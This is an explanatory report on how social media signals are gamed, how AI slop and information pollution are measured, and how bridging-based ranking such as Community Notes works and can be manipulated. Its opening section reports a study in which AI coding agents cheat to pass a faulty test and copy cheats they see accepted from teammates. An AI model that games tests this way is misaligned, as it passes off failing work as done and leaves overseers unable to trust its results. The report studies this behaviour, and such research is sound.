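AI agents can also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test. An agent could obey by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by reporting that the test was wrong.

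When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

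Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted or rejected. Each network contained one agent that always cheated. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

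Vaid's experiments are better evidence about automated accounts that share a model and a record of what worked than about creators in general. A gamed post that stays up and collects likes resembles an accepted cheat, but the agents could see working code for the problem they were solving and reproduce the method at once. A creator who sees a rival's post succeed has to guess whether the thumbnail, the timing, bought likes or luck was responsible. Nearly all the agents were also copies of the same model, so they may have been unusually likely to imitate one another. They did not compete for an audience, and one agent's cheat took nothing away from the others.

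### What slows the spread

A fake signal spreads less as *r* falls, and *r* falls when a post has already reached most of the people who might like it. The repeat reposts on X that Toya and colleagues studied seem to have reached this limit, since they mostly showed a post to the same followers again. Fetzer suggests that splitting audiences between many platforms would make posts reach the limit sooner and so reduce the reward for escalation. But it would also leave people with fewer facts in common, so he does not favour splitting them completely.

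Learning also levels off, but this doesn't undo what users have already learned. Brady and colleagues found that likes had less influence on users in ideologically extreme networks. These users also expressed the most outrage, so they had less left to learn.

Users who ignore popularity can help good posts recover. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes this process in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). If enough people choose the better option despite its low popularity, their choices encourage others to do the same, and it may eventually become the most popular.

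Whether this works depends on how the rest of the audience follows the crowd. Suppose fake likes have given a bad post 90% of the likes and a good one 10%. Of the users who arrive later, 40% pick the better post and 60% follow the crowd. If each follower copies one earlier like at random, the next user picks the good post with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%. That is well above its current share, so its share rises until it has nearly all the likes. But if the followers all pick whichever post is in the lead, the bad post gets 60% of the new likes and stays ahead indefinitely. A feed that puts the leading post at the top pushes users towards picking the leader.

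Audiences also get tired. Chan and colleagues asked participants why they had passed over a particular post, and of the 84 who gave a reason in their own words, 24 said they had had enough of politics. This fatigue reduces the reward for political bait, but careful political writers lose readers too. It can also be slow, as Facebook and YouTube found when their users took months to respond to changes in the quality of their feeds. Brady and colleagues raise the possibility that people can keep expressing outrage online after they have stopped feeling it, in which case exhaustion would do little to reduce the number of angry posts.

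Detection works best before a trick has visibly succeeded. In one of Vaid's experiments, the cheat had no label, and one warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents who cheated from 61 out of 80 to 12. A second warning reduced it to two. In another experiment, the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance helped somewhat, reducing copying from 96% to 68%.

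Rejecting cheats but leaving them visible did not stop cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid did not test deleting the rejected cheats from the record, which would be the closest equivalent to a platform taking down a gamed post.

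## What has been measured of the damage

If gaming degrades a shared information space, we would expect low-value material to take up more of what people see, good material to become harder to find, and people to trust less of what they come across. Researchers have mostly measured the first effect, by counting AI slop and false posts. Most of the evidence on how hard good material is to find comes from search engines, and there is little evidence on trust.

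### AI slop in feeds and search results

The highest count comes from *The TikTok AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. The report looked at what a new account sees. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) studied search results instead, because a feed depends heavily on what its user has already watched. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used software to find machine-written comments on Reddit.

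| Count | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, TikTok, May 2026 | First 500 videos in one new account's feed | Obvious AI visuals, or low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices | 59% |
| Kapwing, YouTube Shorts | First 500 videos in one new account's feed | "AI brainrot" | 21% |
| Stanusch and colleagues, TikTok, June 2025 | Top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland | Any AI-generated imagery | About 25% |
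| La Cava and colleagues, Reddit, 2022–2024 | 9 million long comments in 51 communities | Text that a detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written | At most 8.5% in any community and month |

These figures measure different things. Stanusch and colleagues counted all AI imagery, regardless of quality. Kapwing meant to count only slop, but its rule covers any video with obvious AI visuals, which would include carefully made videos and exclude worthless ones filmed by people. Chloe VS History, a channel with an AI presenter, is a borderline case. Its maker says he wants to bring history to life and criticizes careless competitors, but some viewers complain about mistakes in his videos.

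All five hundred videos came from one account. If the tester paused over strange videos to decide whether AI had made them, the algorithm may have counted those pauses as interest and served more videos like them. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which also used test accounts, treats its findings as an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve, not as an estimate of what real users see. It is sensible to read the 59% the same way.

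How much slop people see depends heavily on what they watch. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular tags. Slop made up 57.4% of the children's videos and about a third of those on science and education, health, and history, but less than 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion. Of 100 videos tagged #cartoonkids, 97 were slop.

The Reddit count is the most conservative. La Cava and colleagues left out comments of fewer than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) because detectors do badly on short texts, and this removed about three-quarters of the comments they had collected. Their highest figure, for r/teenagers in February 2023, may still be too high. They found heavy AI use in that community throughout the study, including the ten months before ChatGPT came out, so the detector may have been flagging some human writing. The data end in 2024, and AI tools have become much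 cheaper and better since then.

Counts that rely on people spotting AI-made content will probably become less accurate. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which participants did only slightly better than chance at telling AI-made material from real material. *After One-Click Video* describes how, since September 2026, creators have also used AI models to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. A program can spell its captions correctly, so these videos can avoid the misshapen lettering that gives other AI videos away. The platforms have published no figures for them. A fall in the counts could therefore mean that there is less slop or that it is harder to spot.

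### The effort of finding something better

According to Kapwing's figures, a new TikTok user scrolls past about 143 slop videos for every 100 other videos, compared with 26 on YouTube Shorts. If recognising and dismissing each slop video takes three seconds, the user loses about seven minutes for every 100 other videos on TikTok and just over one minute on YouTube Shorts.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study by computer scientists at Northwestern University, tested how well TikTok users can improve their feeds by signaling their preferences. These signals changed the feed, but only temporarily, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Someone who wants less of a certain kind of video may have to keep rejecting it.

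*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people define slop, points out that ranking by likes and shares leaves curation to users. On a feed that rewards replies, comments attacking an AI post could help it spread. Kapwing quotes a BBC journalist's observation that these comments often get far more likes than the post itself.

Labels would save users some of this work, but only about half of the AI imagery that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok was labeled. TikTok also lets creators disclose AI use in a hashtag, which users may see only if they expand the description.

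Search engines provide a longer record because websites have tried to game them for decades. Google's 2011 Panda update lowered the rank of poor-quality sites, and later changes made bought links less useful. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that most of Google's major updates came after the last big study of search quality, which used data from 2011.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines, have more affiliate links (which pay a site when a reader buys something) and show signs of poorer writing. Google's updates reduced the spam, but usually only temporarily.

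A newer study found far fewer problems across a wider range of searches. Google used to display a banner when it judged that its results for a query were poor. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found the banner on 0.021% of queries in a first crawl of roughly 1.4 million, and on 0.015% in a second. The three core updates and two spam updates that Google completed during the study had little effect on the average quality of the sites it listed.

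By a third crawl, the banners had disappeared, but many of the queries that had triggered them still produced low-quality results. Google had apparently removed the warning without fixing the problem. Using the banner to measure search quality would therefore have wrongly indicated a complete recovery.

The two studies are compatible. Product reviews attract gaming because a high rank there earns commissions, whereas a high rank in most other searches earns little. But neither study directly measured the effort of searching, which would require giving people the same search tasks every year and timing how long they took to find a good answer.

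### Trust and the fatigue of checking

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of respondents felt that AI content would harm their experience of social media. But people can expect harm without having lost trust, and they often keep using things they disapprove of.

A workplace survey suggests how AI-generated content might reduce trust on social media. Researchers at Stanford University and a consulting firm surveyed 1,150 workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients rated the colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable than before. Office workers know who sent them workslop, but people reading a feed full of strangers may come to distrust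 careful creators too.

Buyers may become choosier when AI-generated work enters a market. CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, began letting designers sell AI-generated work in about 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers still favoured models made by people. But buyers have a good reason to inspect a model before paying for it, while few people would inspect a 15-second video before watching it.

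Checking content is tiring even for people who are never fooled. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's opinion piece *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop* complains about the mental energy it takes to work out whether an advertisement or a short video is synthetic. It offers no measurement, but it describes a burden that a survey about trust could easily miss.

The best way to measure either effect would be to follow the same people for several years while varying how much junk reaches them. Facebook's two-year clickbait experiment came close, but it measured how active users were, not whether they had become less trusting or were bored.

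### An index of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a single index that combines four components, each scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). None of the components can be observed directly, so each has a proxy that a platform or regulator could calculate.

| Component | Proposed stand-in |
|---|---|
| Share of attention that goes to low-quality content | Views of low-quality items ÷ all views |
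| Loss of social welfare compared with the best possible outcome | Complaints, weighted by the severity of the harm ÷ all views |
| Decay of trust | (Departure rate of users who see a lot of pollution − rate of those who see little) ÷ normal departure rate |
| Technological risk | 1 − (detectors' accuracy on new AI models ÷ their accuracy on older material) |

For example, if 6% of heavily exposed users leave in a year, compared with 5% of lightly exposed users and 5% normally, the trust component is 0.2. It is also 0.2 for technology if detectors that used to be right 90% of the time are right 72% of the time about new models. The index is a weighted sum:

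**index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃ + w₄I₄**

Each *I* is a component and each *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and a component gets more weight if a small increase in it does more harm to social welfare. Nobody knows how large these harms are, so Zhang and Zhang suggest setting the weights using theory, data and expert judgement.

The researchers have not fitted the index to data from any platform. They tested it in a simulation with one platform, 100 producers and 300 consumers, and acknowledge that they calibrated the parameters rather than estimating them from evidence. The simulation assumes that AI can replace human labour in making poor content but can only assist it in making good content, so cheaper AI favours poor content. When they cut the cost of AI from 1.4 to 0.6 units, the polluted share of attention rose from 57% to 95%. The size of this effect depends on the assumption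 about labour, which looks less secure as AI gets better at work that used to need experts.

The index had a correlation of −0.84 with social welfare in the simulation, meaning that welfare was usually lower when the index was higher. This is weaker support than it seems, because lost welfare is one of the four components. The simulated policies are a harder test:

| Policy | Welfare (higher is better) | Index (lower is better) | Trust (higher is better) |
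|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.05 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Technological intervention | 79.34 | 0.622 | 0.277 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.636 | 0.272 |

A regulator relying on the index would choose the technological intervention, although the joint policy produced more welfare. Trust fell under both policies, even though the index improved. The first component would still be useful on its own if platforms published the figures it needs, because it measures what people see rather than what creators upload.

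### How much harm exposure does

Sceptics think the alarm is out of proportion. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to look for it. In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Sacha Altay and colleagues argue that people don't believe everything they see or share, so share counts are a poor measure of how many people were misled.

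The University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* reports that less than 1% of content on a typical For You page expressed distrust of institutions such as the media or health care, but that people who looked for conspiracy content found such sentiment regularly.

Complaints about information pollution also predate the feeds now blamed for it. Simon wrote about the poverty of attention in 1971, and spam filled inboxes before most people had a social media account. *After One-Click Video* describes how, more than ten years ago, content farms, one of them a listed company, were already choosing topics by the price of the advertisements and filling in templates cheaply.

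Finally, some people like what others call slop. Kapwing's earlier survey of 15,000 popular YouTube channels found 278 that published only slop, with more than 63 billion views in total, according to *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments scored about as well as human ones and occasionally better. Audiences can also ignore what they don't want. Fast Company Middle East's *Our interest in AI slop is hitting a ceiling* describes an analysis in which AI-generated work made up as much as 44% of uploads on some platforms but only 1% to 3% of streams.

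Part of the disagreement over how much misinformation platforms carry is about which posts to count in the total. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers posts about five contested topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. It reports that about 25% of these posts were misleading on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. These are not shares of everything in a feed. According to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), fact-checkers examined 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, and widely viewed posts were more likely to be picked.

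If posts about health and the war took up 5% of someone's TikTok viewing, and a quarter of those posts were misleading, the misleading ones would make up about 1.25% of the whole feed. That is arguably rare, but the share within those topics matters more if the person acts on what they see about them.

Average exposure can also be low while a small group is heavily exposed. Suppose that false posts make up 1% of all views, and 2% of users account for half of those false views. If everyone views the same number of posts, a quarter of what this small group sees is false, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else. Budak and colleagues themselves want platforms to be accountable for such heavy exposure. Young children who watch cartoons on TikTok may also be heavily exposed to slop, but unlike adults who look for conspiracy theories, they have not sought it out.

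Popularity is an uncertain guide to what people want, because people can only choose from what the feed shows them. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) make a related objection in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, arguing that a paper defending slop's cultural value neglects the social and technical setting in which slop exists. Stanusch and colleagues also mention signs of artificially inflated growth and views on some successful AI channels, so some of the billions of views may not have come from people.

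The sceptics' evidence is mainly about false beliefs, and it doesn't rule out the loss of time. The TikTok user who spends seven minutes dismissing slop loses that time even if every video is harmless and obviously fake. Older kinds of junk also wasted people's time, but that is no reason to ignore the problem now, and email providers built spam filters to deal with an earlier form of it.

### Gaming or abundance

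Some of this harm would occur even if nobody gamed anything. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models what happens when software becomes cheap to make but people have no more time to use it. Every product is equally good, and new ones appear until the last producer only breaks even:

**number of products = (p × A / k) − z**

**attention per product = A / (number of products + z)**

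Here *A* is the total attention available, *p* is what a producer earns per unit of attention, *k* is what a product costs to make, and *z* is the pull of everything else people could do. Suppose there are a million hours of attention, each worth $1 to a producer, and *z* is 1,000. If a product costs $100 to make, there will be 9,000 products with 100 hours of attention each. If the cost falls to $10, there will be 99,000 products with 10 hours each.

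Producers get a tenth of the audience even though nobody has cheated. Users lose nothing in this simple version, because any product is as good as another. In a real feed, where quality varies, users waste time on an abundant supply whenever the ranking fails to sort the good from the bad. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, though many of them may never reach a feed.

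Researchers can trace damage to gaming most confidently in Facebook's clickbait experiment, where activity eventually dropped, because the company chose the affected users at random. The next clearest case is the poor product reviews in search results. Bevendorff and colleagues found that pages optimised for rank and commissions appeared at the top, but they could not show what the results would have looked like if nobody had optimised.

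Engagement figures are harder to interpret. Science Feedback found that low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as many interactions per post per follower as credible ones on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. Engagement bait or bots could explain the gap, but so could smaller, more devoted audiences. Low-credibility accounts were gaining followers significantly faster than credible ones only on X.

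The fatigue of checking and any general loss of trust in what is real can so far be traced only to the abundance of convincing fakes. Once these are common, people have to wonder about every photograph, whether or not anyone has manipulated a ranking to spread the fakes.

AI slop could belong on either side, depending on who posts it. More than 80% of the AI content that Stanusch and colleagues found in TikTok's search results came from accounts that specialise in producing and posting it automatically, which looks like flooding. Kapwing counted videos, not the people who posted them, so its 294 slop videos could have come from 294 people trying out a new tool or from one operator with 50 accounts.

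## Ranking by other signals than engagement

A platform that finds engagement a poor guide to what is worth seeing can instead rank items by what users say they want, or by whether people from opposing camps both approve of them. Researchers have tried both methods, and X has used the second since 2022 to decide which corrections to display under misleading posts.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

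*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with the ones users said they valued. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Each user could take part up to four times. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, judged the mood and politics of each, and said whether they wanted to see others like it.

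The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
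| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the personalised selection only slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed. Anyone judging the ranking by time spent would have concluded that it served users well on politics too.

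The audit may understate the ranking's influence because it was only a snapshot. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because those did well, the chronological feed would also have become angrier, and the gap between it and the ranked feed would be smaller than the ranking's total effect.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the participants' answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the personalised one. But nearly all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the personalised feed.

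Many tweets had the same score. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile without favouring the user's own side any more than before. They had only twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so they could not tell whether users would welcome civil tweets from opponents if more were available.

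### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes, in which X's users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. Meta now runs a version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have been testing their own. Community Notes uses the method to select notes, not posts, but it could rank anything people rate.

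Twitter's staff described the method in a paper named after the project's original title, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues' *Birdwatch* (2022). Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for numbers that reproduce all the ratings as closely as possible with this formula:

**predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)**

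Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how lenient this rater is. The two *f* values place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, the rater is likely to approve of the note because it suits the rater's outlook. The term i(note) is the approval that neither leniency nor outlook can explain. X displays a note if i(note) reaches 0.40.

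The program estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without any data on their politics. It places people who tend to approve of the same notes close together on a scale, which in practice usually corresponds to the political left and right.

The program picks the numbers that make this total as small as possible, summed over all the ratings:

**(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i(rater)² + i(note)²) + 0.03 × (f(rater)² + f(note)²)**

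The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the others penalise large numbers. Because the penalty on the *i* values is five times the penalty on the *f* values, the program attributes approval to shared outlook where possible. It attributes approval to the note itself only when shared outlook can't explain it, which happens when people at both ends of the scale approve. In that case, raising f(note) to match the approval at one end would wrongly predict disapproval at the other.

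Suppose μ and i(rater) add up to 0.3 for everyone, and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the −0.5 camp | nobody rated it | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the +0.5 camp | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of helpful ratings | 100% | 80% |
| f(note) | 0.73 | 0 |
| i(note) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
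| Displayed? | No | Yes |

Note A has unanimous support, but outlook accounts for more than half of it. The formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.96, close to the 1 that everyone gave. With the raters' values fixed, even a thousand more votes from the same camp would leave the note's score below 0.32. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have displayed A instead of B.

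In X's 2022 version, the program ran once, dropped raters whose early votes had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, and then ran again. X now also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans also rated the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. In a larger survey the following April, the new method reduced agreement by 26%, so the first result probably overstated its effect.

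### Faking agreement and blocking it

Bulk voting can raise a like count, but it fails here for the same reason that note A does. Agreement between fake accounts counts only if they otherwise appear to disagree with one another.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated such an operation using X's public data. Their invented accounts first built rating histories that gave them a range of viewpoints, then backed the same note. Fewer than ten extra ratings would have pushed up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-average scores over the threshold. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be pushed over it with so few extra ratings.

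Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. Each fake rating would cost roughly 2,000 times the 2020 price of an Instagram like, but an attacker would need only a handful. The estimate covers the basic formula without X's other safeguards, which include a search for accounts that keep voting together. Those safeguards should raise the cost most for anyone who reuses accounts.

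Most of the researchers work or have worked on Community Notes, and X has already adopted a defence based on their findings. X calculates a second score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

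Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, since a rule that requires agreement gives each side something like a veto. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published program on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of them consistently voted down notes they recognised as helpful, no helpful notes got through. These raters did not have to coordinate. The program identified and removed most of them when they were few, but larger numbers shifted the consensus it used to assess every rater.

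In the simulation, more than 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished in every realistic set-up, even with honest raters. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. These percentages depend on assumptions about how people rate, and they don't measure X's actual error rate.

There is less evidence of real attempts. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, lists an investigation of a "pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes". Politically motivated voting can have the same effect without being organised, and it is hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement.

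### Speed, coverage and effect

Notes take hours to write, and raters then need several more to agree on them. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that the first comment disputing a post typically appeared within six minutes, while the note appeared after a median of 9.7 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 until it received a verdict.

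These figures are consistent with the total delay that the non-profit ISD (2025) reported to Meta's Oversight Board, a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. The wait can be longer in emergencies. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, ISD found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received notes, which took an average of 46 hours to appear.

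The rating stage has not become much faster. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street Institute of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found a median of about six hours between when a note was written and when it received a verdict. Most notes never receive a verdict, either because too few people rated them or because their support came from only one side.

This problem is worst on contested subjects. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that X's Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it had identified about the American midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). ISD suspects a trade-off, in which people trust the notes partly because they seldom appear on the most divisive posts.

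Raters' attention is the scarce resource, and note writers compete for it much as creators compete for an audience. X has let AI systems write notes since 2025, which reduces the work of writing notes but not of rating them. In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how X rations raters' attention by letting an AI writer submit more notes if a larger share of its earlier ones succeeded.

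So far, AI writers have used raters' time more efficiently than people have. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The researcher Renée DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that by October six AI writers dominated the system and X ran all six. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X now supplies many of the notes they rate.

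A visible note reduces the spread of a post. In a randomised test that Wojcik and colleagues reported, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users from whom Twitter hid the notes. A note has less effect if it arrives late. If a post has already had 80% of its eventual reposts when the note appears, and the note cuts the rest by 30%, the total falls by only 6%.

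### Field tests of reordered feeds

Around the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which some users got a chronological feed, no reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or no political advertisements. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

Later researchers stopped depending on the platforms' cooperation and used browser extensions, which can rearrange a feed before the user sees it. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using one on X to move posts likely to increase hostility between parties further down the feed. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The researchers measured only warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. After ten days, participants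 who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards that party than those whose feeds were unchanged.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X and ran it for up to six months around the 2024 election. They chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five rankings or to a control group with unchanged feeds.

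| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals held typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
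| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| **All five together** | | **−0.027** |

The combined result corresponds to narrowing the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarisation in the United States has been growing by roughly 0.6 degrees a year, so the rankings undid about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

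All five estimates for polarisation were in the same direction, and the differences between the rankings may be due to chance. Diverse Approval was the most similar to bridging-based ranking, but it did not produce a significant result by itself. It also used a language model's predictions of what each party would approve of, whereas Community Notes uses ratings by real people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a feed would work if it ranked posts by actual approval from both sides.

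Platforms might worry about losing users' time. Participants with altered feeds spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking was apparently not the best available for keeping people on the platform, so at least that company could have reduced hostility without losing users' time. Diverse Approval was again the exception, since people who had it spent less time on X.

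Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because they replaced posts that people had chosen with posts from strangers. Add News had the largest effect on polarisation but also reduced enjoyment the most. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones had a similar effect on polarisation without significantly reducing enjoyment, which makes it the most promising of the five.

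The experiment reached people only on desktop computers. Most social media use is on phones, so the effects might be larger if every feed changed. Only 3,739 of the 16,823 people who answered the first survey also answered the last, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

A chronological feed, which uses no predictions, seems to do less to reduce polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic feed and the chronological one. Stray and colleagues summarise the results as mixed for engagement and political opinions, with no change in affective polarisation. The Meta experiments are consistent with this. Removing the engagement ranking still leaves whatever people have posted, while the rankings that worked selected for particular qualities or added better material.

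### When creators can respond

In all these experiments, researchers reordered or replaced posts for a small number of viewers. A creator with a million followers would not notice that a few dozen of them had a browser extension, and so had no reason to write differently. The tests therefore measured the effect of changing which existing posts people saw. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everybody, creators would also change what they wrote.

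Stray and colleagues argue that if the ranking favours constructive posts, journalists, politicians and other prominent creators may start writing them. After Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, political parties and publishers complained that the change had pushed them towards outrage, which suggests that creators respond when the rewards change for everyone at once.

But creators would also have a reason to imitate whatever the new ranking detects. Software that rewards compassion and curiosity detects the language people usually use to express them, and a language model can produce that language for any purpose. An invented story about a kind stranger might score higher than an honest but dry account of a budget. Creators could game Diverse Approval with the method El and Zou used with simulated audiences, by testing drafts on a similar language model until one pleased both simulated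 parties.

Add News is harder to imitate because it draws on a fixed list of outlets, but a good new publication gets no benefit until someone adds it. With surveys, a platform can choose respondents at random, as X now does when it checks its notes, so an operator with a thousand fake accounts cannot make them all count. Milli, Pierson and Garg assessed ranking weights by how hard a signal is to inflate. Random surveys do well against fake engagement by that test, but they give less protection against bait that people sincerely enjoy.

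In June 2024, X made likes private for all its users at once, so that only a post's author could see who else had liked it. People could now like posts by extremists or pornographic performers with less risk to their reputation. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such posts gained likes. They compared these posts with posts by actors, singers, gamers and technology commentators, using 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after. They found no detectable increase in likes on the risky posts, relative either to likes on the other posts or to reposts, which stayed public.

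In a separate survey of 203 users, some said they would be slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but average willingness barely changed. This suggests that small changes in how a signal looks to users may not alter what they do. It does not show how creators respond to a new signal, because likes counted towards ranking both before and after they became private.

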